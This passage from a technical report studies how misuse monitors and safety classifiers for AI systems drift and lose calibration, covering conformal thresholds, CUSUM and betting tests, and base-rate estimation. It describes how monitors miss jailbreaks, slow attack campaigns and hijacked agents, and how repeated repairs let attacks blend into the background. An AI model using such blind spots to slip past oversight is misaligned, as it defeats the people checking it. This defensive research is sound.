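Cases that raise no alarm can be treated as harmless with few errors. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses a tenth of those, this assumption is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Alarms take more work because they have to be reviewed. In the example at the start of this report, a million requests produced about 1,090 alarms. A company might well be able to review that many, but the verdicts could take days, and the threshold would not respond in the meantime.

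If reviewers can check only a random tenth of the alarms, the operator can count each confirmed false alarm as ten. The correction is still right on average, but each adjustment after a confirmed false alarm is ten times as large, so the step size has to be smaller. With no review, the operator could count every alarm as false. Nearly all alarms are false while targets are rare, but this method would also raise the threshold during a wave of real attacks.

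### Weighting the reference cases

Another approach is to keep the conformal p-value and let some reference cases count for more than others. The weighted p-value is

*p* = (1 + total weight of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + total weight of all reference scores)

If the mix of harmless traffic has changed, the operator can give extra weight to the kinds of request that have become more common. Hennhöfer and colleagues set out two conditions for this to restore the false alarm rate. Each kind of harmless request must receive the same scores as before, and every kind in the new traffic must appear in the reference data, because weighting can't make up for a missing kind.

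A kind of prompt that does appear in the reference set may still have too few examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference prompts are security questions, and security questions grow from 1% to 20% of the traffic. Each of the ten then needs a weight of 20, while an ordinary prompt gets about 0.8. One high-scoring security question now adds 0.02 to the p-value of any case that scores below it. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold can't be lower than the highest of the ten scores, so those ten prompts largely determine it. The 1,000 weighted prompts are about as informative as 215 equally weighted ones.

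Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct for than a change in the traffic mix. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, found that weighting was no substitute for reference data containing the same manipulation as the new traffic.

When the background drifts, it is natural to give recent cases more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Barber and colleagues that limits how much drift can then raise the false alarm rate. Each reference case can add at most its share of the total weight, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how noticeable swapping that case with the new one would be. Cases from an unchanged background add nothing, but if 10% of the weight is still on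 cases from before a large shift, the theorem allows a detector with a 1% target to reach a false alarm rate of almost 11%.

The IBM researchers' method learns the weights for past forecast errors instead of fixing them in advance. A general-purpose forecasting model, already trained on many other series, predicts a signal's values from 1 to 15 steps ahead, and the size of each forecast error is a score. The method calculates a weighted p-value for each of the 15 forecasts and takes the median. If the weights are right, the p-values of normal data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten measurements, the method adjusts the weights to make the recent p-values more evenly spread. The adjustment can also give more weight to older errors, such as those from the same point in a repeating cycle.

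The method does not require checking whether past alarms were correct, so it avoids the main practical obstacle to the updates of Gibbs and Candès. The table shows false alarm rates for three forecasting models, averaged over seven benchmark datasets, with the calibration error in percentage points after each rate. The Gaussian baseline assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed.

| Forecasting model | Gaussian | Unweighted conformal | Learned weights |
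|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 12.3% / 7.5 | 11.1% / 3.8 | 7.7% / 2.5 |
| TTM | 12.8% / 8.1 | 12.0% / 4.4 | 8.2% / 2.9 |
| TiRex | 11.9% / 9.0 | 10.7% / 3.8 | 8.4% / 2.5 |

Dropping the normal distribution reduced calibration error more than learning the weights did. The false alarm rates varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 10 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also chose the thresholds with hindsight to give the best detection results, so these rates don't show how well an operator could hit a target chosen in advance.

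Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that the method flags the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to it, which they consider an advantage because it reduces alarms. One alarm may be enough for an engineer watching a pump, but a misuse monitor that behaved this way would stop flagging a long attack soon after it began, much as a radar using a clutter map stops detecting a hovering helicopter. One of the paper's main detection measures, the point-adjusted F1 score, would not reveal the problem, because it counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

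### Frozen, growing and rolling reference data

Many operators will prefer something simpler, such as recalculating an ordinary threshold every month. They then have to choose which pool of past cases to calculate it from. A frozen pool never changes, a growing pool keeps every case, and a rolling pool keeps only those from the most recent months.

Suppose the background doubles, as in the earlier example, when the operator has two years of data. The target is 1%, and traffic is the same every month.

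| Months since the shift | Frozen pool | Growing pool | Rolling six-month pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 10% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared frozen, growing-pool and rolling thresholds on Android malware. They ran ten classifiers and several variants over 30 months of apps, from July 2022 to December 2024. Each could refer its most uncertain predictions to human analysts, with a quota of 400 a month. The rolling method set the threshold at the 2,400th highest uncertainty score from the previous six months, which would have given an average of 400 referrals a month over that period. It needed no labels and kept referrals closer to the quota than the other two did.

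It still missed the quota regularly. On average, the quota was 11.7% of the apps arriving each month. Of 16 combinations of classifier and uncertainty score, 13 referred too few apps, between 8.9% and 11.4%. The other three referred too many, at 12.7%, 16.2% and 23.6%.

Falling traffic probably explains much of the shortfall. Over the test period, arrivals fell from about 5,600 apps a month to about 1,700. If the decline was steady, the previous six months averaged about 16% more apps per month than the current month, so a threshold set by count would refer only about 10.1% of apps even if the scores hadn't changed. The median of the 13 low results is also about 10.1%. Setting the threshold to refer a fixed share of apps would remove this error, although the number of referrals would then rise and fall with traffic.

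Traffic volume can't explain why some combinations referred too many apps. The highest figure, 23.6%, came from the CADE classifier with its own output probabilities as the measure of uncertainty. The same classifier, making the same predictions, referred 12.7% when the measure was an app's distance from familiar examples. How well a rolling threshold works depends on how well the last six months of scores predict the next month's, and for some scores they predict it poorly.

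A shorter window follows the background more closely but contains fewer cases. A service with 200 sessions a month would take 15 months to collect the 2,995 harmless cases needed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. By then, the oldest cases might no longer be relevant.

Old cases can remain useful if the operator recalculates their scores. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, study forecasting models that learn continually. Earlier versions of the model produced its old errors, so those errors may not indicate how large its errors are now. Whenever new data arrive, their method uses the latest version to recalculate every error in the reference pool. Compared with other adaptive methods, it returned error rates to the target sooner after a shift and produced forecast ranges up to about 30% narrower. The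 method is practical only for certain kinds of model, where a formula replaces the repeated retraining that the calculation would otherwise need.

When an AI company updates a model, it could similarly run its stored harmless prompts through the new version, rescore them with the probe, and set a new threshold from the results. This would take little effort and would correct for the kind of shift that Shire and Kim found after model updates, but the threshold would still be wrong if users had also begun to send different kinds of requests.

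## Detecting that the background has changed

An adaptive threshold moves before anyone knows why the scores have changed. An operator can instead leave the threshold where it is, run a separate test for changes in the traffic, and recalibrate only when that test raises a drift alarm. Someone can then investigate the cause before the threshold changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the model, its tools, its retrieval system or its refusal policy as well as from users' prompts. Drift can also come from a wave of attacks, in which case raising the threshold to reduce alarms would be a mistake. The disadvantage of waiting is that the threshold stays wrong until the drift alarm comes and someone resets it.

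### Why a daily check raises false alarms

The obvious test compares recent scores with reference scores every day and raises a drift alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a year of such checks will almost certainly produce false drift alarms. If each check uses new data, 365 stable days will produce about 18 false alarms on average, and the chance of having none is 0.95³⁶⁵, or about 7 in a billion.

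*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem on language models that grade other systems' answers. A rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false drift alarms on 75% of stable streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

Dividing the 5% among all 365 checks would limit the chance of a false drift alarm to 5% for the year. But each check would then need evidence that arises by chance only once in 7,300 days, so the test would miss small changes. It would also test each day separately, even though ten slightly high days in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

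### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, does combine them. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the rule for detecting an increase:

*U*(new) = max(0, *U*(old) + *X* − *μ*₀ − *K*)

*X* is the latest measurement, *μ*₀ is its normal average, and *K* is half the smallest increase worth detecting quickly. The test raises a drift alarm when *U* passes a limit *H*. In normal conditions *X* − *μ*₀ − *K* is negative on average, so *U* keeps falling back to zero. If the average of *X* rises by more than *K*, this quantity becomes positive on average and *U* climbs.

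Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 requests a day and flags 1% of them, so it raises about 100 alarms a day with a standard deviation of about 10. The operator wants to detect an increase to 110 and sets *K* to 5 and *H* to 50. In this run, the increase begins on day 5.

| Day | Alarms | Alarms minus 105 | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
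| 5 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 106 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 118 | 13 | 21 |
| 8 | 103 | −2 | 19 |
| 9 | 115 | 10 | 29 |
| 10 | 109 | 4 | 33 |
| 11 | 119 | 14 | 47 |
| 12 | 114 | 9 | 56 |

The drift alarm comes on day 12, although no single day was more than two standard deviations above normal. If the daily counts are roughly normally distributed, this test raises a false drift alarm about once every 940 days and takes about 10 days on average to detect the increase. A single-day limit with the same false alarm rate would be about 131 alarms and would take about 50 days to detect the same increase.

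These figures depend heavily on knowing how much the count normally varies. If weekends and holidays increase the standard deviation from 10 to 20, the same test raises a false drift alarm about every 27 days. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes this objection to CUSUM for AI systems. The usual ways of choosing *H* assume that the distribution before the change is known or has a simple form, which is rarely true of prompts and answers.

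Machine-learning researchers call this method the Page–Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that machine-learning versions usually replace the fixed *μ*₀ with the average of all measurements so far. A slow change can then raise the baseline it is compared against.

A CUSUM can also track whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes. For each outcome, Franck and colleagues divide the probability it would have if the forecast were miscalibrated by the probability the forecast gave it, then add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. They set their alarm limits by simulation, aiming for one false drift alarm every 200 steps, and got one every 205 to 234. When they distorted the probabilities, for example by doubling the odds, detection took 14 to 43 steps on average.

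### Betting that something has changed

A CUSUM always raises a false drift alarm eventually, and the threshold *H* only controls how long that takes on average. Betting tests can limit the chance of ever raising one.

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, case after case, that something has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has. The gambler can't go into debt, and while nothing changes, no strategy makes the money grow on average. Ville's inequality then says

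P(wealth ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

For an *α* of 5%, the test raises a drift alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20. The inequality holds because a gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an average wealth of at least 20 times the chance of getting there. That average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so the chance is at most 1 in 20. The operator can check the wealth after every case, for as long as the monitor runs, without weakening the guarantee.

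Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use such a test to watch the error rate of a detector with a fixed threshold. After each case whose true label is known, they multiply the wealth by

1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*)

where *z* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, *ε* is the error rate the operator will accept, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. Suppose reviewers check harmless cases for false alarms, and *ε* is 1%. With *λ* at about 1.01, each false alarm doubles the wealth and each correct decision reduces it by about 1%. At a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, the gains and losses balance on average. If the rate jumps to 10%, as in the earlier example of a background that doubles, the wealth reaches 20 after about 50 harmless cases, five of them false alarms. The adaptive conformal threshold needed six false alarms to correct itself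 after the same jump.

That speed applies when the change comes at the start. Under fair bets, average wealth stays at 1 because a few lucky runs do very well, while a typical run loses money. After 1,000 stable cases, typical wealth in this example is about 0.04, and the test needs about 100 cases to detect the jump. After 10,000 stable cases, it needs about 570. Timans and colleagues reduce this loss by choosing *λ* from recent errors, but their bound on the delay is still larger when the change comes later.

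If the gambler's wealth were reset to 1 whenever it fell below 1, its logarithm would be a CUSUM statistic. This statistic would respond quickly even to a late change, but Ville's inequality would no longer apply because the resets add money.

Timans and colleagues tried their test on an image classifier that received a growing share of pictures unlike its training data. A simple running average of the error rate stayed close to the true rate but raised too many false drift alarms. The betting tests kept false drift alarms within the 10% limit but took longer to detect drift.

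The test needs labels, which are expensive for an AI monitor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In one experiment, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised a drift alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, which was only about 30 steps sooner than using human labels alone. It kept false drift alarms below its 15% target.

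### PITMonitor, step by step

Farran's PITMonitor is a betting test for models that predict a number along with their uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. When the outcome arrives, calculate the probability that the model had given to a value no higher than that outcome. If the model gave a 30% chance to values up to the one that occurred, the result is 0.3.
2. Rank this number among all the earlier ones and convert the rank to a p-value, as conformal methods do. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
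3. Bet on where the next p-value will fall. PITMonitor divides the range into 100 bins and bets most on the bins that past p-values have favoured. If a bin has received 3% of them instead of 1%, a p-value that lands there triples the wealth.
4. Divide the starting money among gamblers who begin at different cases, because nobody knows when the change will come. The gambler who begins at case *t* receives 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), and these shares add up to 1.
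5. Raise a drift alarm when the total wealth reaches 1/*α*.

Keeping track of all those gamblers takes a single line of arithmetic per case:

*M*(new) = *e* × (*M*(old) + 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)))

where *M* is the total wealth and *e* is the payoff from step 3.

The test guarantees that if the numbers from step 1 are independent and keep the same distribution, the chance of ever raising a drift alarm is at most *α*. The model must be stable but doesn't need to be well calibrated, and the operator needs no clean reference period. The guarantee doesn't cover how often or how quickly the test detects real changes, and it doesn't hold if the numbers vary with the season or the time of day. Any change in the distribution can trigger a drift alarm, including one caused by an improvement in the model's calibration.

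Late changes are harder to detect here too. A gambler who begins after 2,500 stable cases starts with about one six-millionth of a unit and must multiply it by 125 million to trigger a drift alarm alone. The p-values also become evenly spread again as changed cases fill the ranking, so the evidence may disappear if the test takes too long.

Farran simulated 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false drift alarm in 3.8% of them, within the 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 when the change began in one part of the input space and spread.

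ADWIN, an older method that compares windows of varying length, did better in this experiment. Its false drift alarm rate was 0.9% and its delays were 27, 27 and 115 cases, though it has no guarantee for longer streams. Page–Hinkley with its software's default settings raised a false drift alarm in 99.6% of streams. When *Who Drifted* calibrated Page–Hinkley on its own data, the false drift alarm rate fell to between 3% and 8%, but the test caught a subtle change in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other. Without calibration, a betting test in the same paper had a 3% false drift alarm rate and caught that change in 97% and 83% of streams, respectively.

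### Four safety classifiers and five shifts

PITMonitor requires the outcome of each prediction. Leong studied what an operator can do with a safety classifier's scores alone. His main monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the beginning of the stream. For every score level, it calculates the share of each set that falls below that level. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, and the monitor raises a drift alarm when this statistic is large enough.

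Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. The table gives the average number of prompts between the change and the drift alarm. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters, and the other two are language models with 8 to 9 billion.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
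| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful text inside long documents | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Harmful prompts with optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised a drift alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. By that standard, the monitor detected 694 of 800 shifts, or 86.8%. In the other 106, it missed no shifts but raised a drift alarm before the change, on the matching stream, or both.

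This is easier than detecting a change in harmless traffic. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so the monitor was largely detecting that a safety classifier gives harmful prompts higher scores. The whole stream also changed at once. Leong's software cut off each long document after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

A larger reference sample made the monitor much more sensitive. In one test with 100 reference scores, normal variation was so large that the gap had to reach 0.292 to count as a change. Even if every new prompt outscored every old one, about 30 of the 100 recent prompts would have to be new to produce that gap. With 500 reference scores, a gap of 0.187 was enough. When new prompts made up 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in all ten streams with 500 reference scores, but in only four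 with 100. Operators usually have far more than 100 past scores, so using a larger sample takes almost no extra effort.

Small, lasting changes are still hard to detect with a window of 100. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected harmful prompts at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of the traffic. A CUSUM did so at 4%, although it took about 930 prompts. At 12%, the CUSUM took 88 prompts and the KS monitor took 1,421.

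The 5.4-fold rise in false alarms mentioned earlier came from harmless traffic that Leong built from five sources, including programming, creative writing and long conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because it counted any difference from the original reference prompts as drift. Recalibration lowered the rate to 2.6%. In one of two runs of the same experiment, the CUSUM raised false drift alarms on every stream, while in the other its false-alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the CUSUM's advantage on weak signals is hard to rely on in mixed traffic.

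### A correction that failed silently

After a drift alarm, Leong's system tried to correct itself by giving more weight to the reference cases that most resembled the new traffic. To estimate the weights, it trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the internal numbers that the safety classifier computes for each prompt. The more an old prompt looked like a new one to this second classifier, the larger its weight, within limits of 0.1 and 10.

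The correction had no effect for three of the four safety classifiers. The simple classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to not weighting them at all. The software reported no error, and a standard measure of how much data the weighted sample represents was 300 out of 300, which normally looks ideal.

Part of the cause is that each prompt is represented by 768 to 4,096 internal numbers. With only a few hundred prompts, a classifier can nearly always find some combination of these numbers that separates two groups, even if the grouping is meaningless. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unchanged prompts into two groups. For Text-Moderation, the simple classifier was 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on, but no better than chance on others.

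Compressing the internal numbers to 32 before estimating the weights helped. The system outputs a set of possible labels for each prompt, and the set should contain the true label 90% of the time. On the jailbreak collection, compression raised the actual rate from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test compression on the other shifts. All his reference cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the results don't show how well reweighting would handle a change in harmless traffic. An operator who uses reweighting should at least check how many weights are at the limit.

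### Watching "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately

A company that monitors only how often its classifier blocks something would miss the most dangerous kind of change, because harmful requests that get through count as ordinary traffic. Suppose a classifier blocks 5% of exchanges. If new harmful exchanges that it never blocks come to make up 2% of traffic, the block rate falls only to 4.9%.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) check passed and blocked exchanges separately for signs of error. They train two small probes on the classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is right under the operator's written policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. For each kind of verdict, one CUSUM counts estimates below 0.5 and another counts estimates below 0.95. A rise in doubtful "safe" verdicts probably means the classifier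 is missing harm, and a rise in doubtful "unsafe" verdicts probably means it is blocking harmless exchanges.

They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm kept out of the probes' training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary exchanges, and then one category's share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They ran the test ten times for each category, and all 100 runs raised a drift alarm. The category's median share at the first alarm was 11.5%. By then, about 420 exchanges from the category had already gone through the classifier.

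The monitor also raised a drift alarm in 14 of 90 streams with no injected category. That is within the 30% Sandoval and Topcu had allowed, but each stream had only 19,000 monitored exchanges. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would get about eight false drift alarms daily, unless it set the limits for a longer period.

A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false drift alarms in the 90 streams. The probes therefore detected drift slightly faster than the KS test but somewhat less reliably. Their main advantages are that they indicate the direction of the error and that an operator can retrain them to correct it.

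### Audit, refit, accept

Franck and colleagues describe two responses to a drift alarm. The quick one is to recalibrate on recent data and carry on. They think it is probably better to ask people who know the application what has changed. The cause might be an updated model, different operating conditions, or new kinds of case.

Sandoval and Topcu turn the quick response into a procedure with a check at the end:

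1. Label 300 new exchanges drawn from the traffic mix at the time of the drift alarm. In their experiments, a language model applying the written policy supplied the labels.
2. Refit the probes, which can reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. The classifier itself stays as it is.
3. Test the result on another 300 labelled exchanges. Accept it if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the share of harmless exchanges blocked is no more than 5 points above.
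4. If it fails, label another 300 and try again, up to four attempts in all.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, retrain the classifier.

The procedure ended in an accepted repair in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When Sandoval and Topcu let the audits continue until the data ran out, the number of episodes ending in an accepted repair rose to 87.

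"Repaired" means that the system met the standard, but it may already have been close to doing so. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The acceptance test is also imprecise. In one episode, only 47 of its 300 exchanges were harmful, so a single harmful exchange moved recall by about 2 points. The standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop. The episode that Sandoval and Topcu chose for retraining had failed this test repeatedly, but the refitted probes passed on a larger set of 2,820 exchanges without retraining. A company that can afford more labels should probably use some of them for the acceptance test.

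Repeated repairs can gradually make new campaigns harder to detect. After each repair, the procedure adds the new category to the reference traffic at the share it had reached when the drift alarm came. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns this way. Two sequences ended with a campaign that never raised a drift alarm, one about fraud and the other about material harm, although both categories had been detectable in every run when they came first. By then, earlier campaigns made up 54% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other. As with the hovering helicopter in a clutter map, the targets had become part of the background. Without a drift alarm there was no audit, so nobody labelled any exchanges that could have shown whether these campaigns did harm.

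### Changes that scores cannot reveal

Monitoring without labels has a limit that better statistics can't remove. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states that any statistic that depends only on the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, even if the correct answers change. For example, a company might tighten its policy and forbid a type of chemistry question it used to allow. If users keep sending the same questions, every score, probe reading and block rate stays the same, while the share of forbidden requests that get through jumps.

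The inputs can also change in ways that barely affect the chosen statistic. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older online comments and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall change in the text was well below their limit for a drift alarm, and the share of comments that the classifier called toxic fell by 0.1 percentage points. But the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.2 points, to 7.7% of all comments. Part of that rise may come from a larger share of toxic comments rather than a weaker classifier, but only the measures that used labels detected the increase.

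Labels often arrive too late to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor that worked without labels detected the drop reliably. A test based on precision reacted soon after the decline began if labels came immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the test raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

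Planted cases avoid the delay because the operator knows their labels in advance. *Who Drifted* has the grading model score a fixed set of items repeatedly, so a change in those scores points to a change in the grader rather than in the system it grades. An AI company could do the same with 200 harmful requests. If an update lowered its monitor's detection probability from 90% to 80%, the expected number of misses would rise from 20 to 40 on the first run after the update. But a fixed set can reveal only changes in the monitor or in the model it reads. Someone has to keep writing new requests to test whether the monitor still catches what attackers are sending now.

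## When targets become more or less common

If the number of aircraft in the sky doubles, a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) radar raises about twice as many real alarms, but its false alarm rate stays the same. The radar sets its threshold from the background, so extra aircraft don't change it unless they fly close enough together to mask one another. The difference between total alarms and false alarms matters for AI monitors because their operators often find it easier to hold the total number of alarms steady than the false alarm rate.

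An operator can count flags without labelling any traffic, so the obvious rule is to adjust the threshold until the monitor flags only as much as the review team can read each day. Herzog and colleagues set thresholds this way for malware classifiers, aiming for 400 referrals a month. Their thresholds apply to the classifier's uncertainty, so a surge of easily recognised malware need not raise them. A surge of attacks would raise a misuse monitor's threshold, because its scores measure how harmful a request looks.

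The share of all cases that raise an alarm is

flag rate = *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*

If *d* is 90%, *f* is 0.1% and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests produce about 1,090 flags, of which 90 are correct. As long as correct flags are such a small share of the total, holding the flag rate steady is nearly the same as holding *f* steady. If harmful requests doubled, the flag count would rise by only 8%, and a slightly higher threshold would bring it back down.

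Now suppose harmful requests rise to 1 in 100. The million requests contain 10,000 harmful ones, so a monitor limited to 1,090 flags can catch at most 11% of them, however good its scores are. At its old threshold it would catch 9,000. Reviewers would see no sign of the problem in the queue, because it would be the usual length and nearly every request in it would be harmful.

### Two causes of a doubled flag count

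Suppose the number of flags in the worked example doubles, from 1,090 to 2,180 per million requests. If harmful requests are as rare as before, the false alarm rate must have risen to about 0.21%. If the false alarm rate is unchanged, harmful requests must have become about thirteen times as common.

| Per million requests | Before | False alarm rate has risen | Harm has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
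| Flags | 1,090 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 1,312 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 10 | 131 |
| Real cases expected among 50 random flags | 4 | 2 | 27 |

These explanations can't be distinguished by the flag count alone, and they call for opposite responses. If the background has shifted, a higher threshold restores the old false alarm rate. If harmful requests have become more common, a threshold that halves the flags leaves only 1,090, so it misses at least 222 of the 1,312 harmful requests.

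Reviewing 50 flags is enough to tell the two explanations apart. The sample would usually contain 0 to 5 real cases under the first explanation and 20 to 34 under the second. Even ten flags would usually be enough. Reviewers need to pick the flags at random, because the highest-scoring ones include a larger share of real cases under either explanation. If both causes are at work, the result will fall in between. For example, 15 real cases out of 50 would imply about 650 real cases among the 2,180 flags, compared with 90 before.

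This is a modest amount of work, since *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 malware samples a day.

### Rare targets barely move the count

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this to an imagined small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it can falsely flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected operators to ignore such a system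 completely. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A high false alarm rate also hides changes in the base rate. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises one false alarm and two real ones on a typical day, or 21 alarms a week. If intrusions doubled, the weekly total would rise to 35, which an operator would probably notice. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would rise from 714 to 728, and that increase of 14 is well within the normal variation of about 27.

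Detectors of hijacked AI agents are in a worse position. For the detector that Abbasi and colleagues found to have a precision of 7.6%, doubling the attacks would raise the flag count by only about 6%. When they changed the mix of harmless sessions but kept the number of attacks the same, the flag count varied threefold. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model judges each of the agent's actions. With an openly available model as the judge, it ranked attacks better than the first detector did, with an AUROC of 0.930, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would still be only 9.6%.

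### Estimating the base rate from flags

Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives an estimate of how common targets are:

*π* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no targets. The denominator is how much the flag rate would rise if every case changed from background to target. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimate to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

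When targets are rare, an accurate estimate depends almost entirely on knowing *f*. The table applies the formula to the original 1,090 flags per million under slightly different assumptions about the monitor. The true base rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Assumed *f* | Assumed *d* | Estimated harmful requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.090% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.095% | 90% | 1.6 |
| 0.100% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 0.105% | 90% | 0.4 |
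| 0.110% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 0.100% | 80% | 1.1 |

A relative error of 5% in *f* changes the estimate by more than half, while an error of ten percentage points in *d* changes it by about an eighth. Even if *f* is exactly right, the number of flags in a million requests varies by about 33 by chance, which moves the estimate by about 0.4 per 10,000.

A base rate can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when its classifier's flag rate falls below the 3.2% expected from false positives alone. A monitor's operator shouldn't take such a zero as evidence that nobody is misusing the system.

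Reviewing flags gives a much better estimate for the same effort. The base rate is the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that are real, divided by *d*. Reviewers can estimate that share directly, so the operator doesn't need to know *f*. In the worked example, 300 randomly chosen flags would contain about 25 real ones, enough to estimate the base rate to within about 20% if *d* is known. The operator would need about 3 million labelled harmless requests to measure *f* well enough for the Rogan–Gladen formula to match that precision, even if the flag rate were known perfectly.

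The same problem arises when a language model does the reviewing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable ones, about half of its positives are false. If the model also catches 90% of violations, the measured rate is 90% too high. Missing a tenth of the violations can lower the measured rate by only a tenth, so for rare content the errors mostly push the estimate up. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect. Its staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts.

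Another remedy is to use the formula only where targets are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of road crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which appear in about one report in a thousand. According to the paper, a corrected count at that rate is meaningless unless the classifier produces almost no false positives. The paper applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher. An AI company could likewise apply the formula only to exchanges that the first stage of its cascade has passed on. The count would leave out any harmful requests that the first stage missed.

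Changes are easier to estimate than levels. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a classifier of drug molecules, the false alarm term cancels when one flag rate is subtracted from another:

change in *π* = change in flag rate / (*d* − *f*)

For the doubled flags, this gives an increase of about 12 harmful requests per 10,000, and a 10% error in *f* barely affects it. But the error cancels only if *f* was the same in both periods, and the operator doesn't know that when the flags double.

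### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

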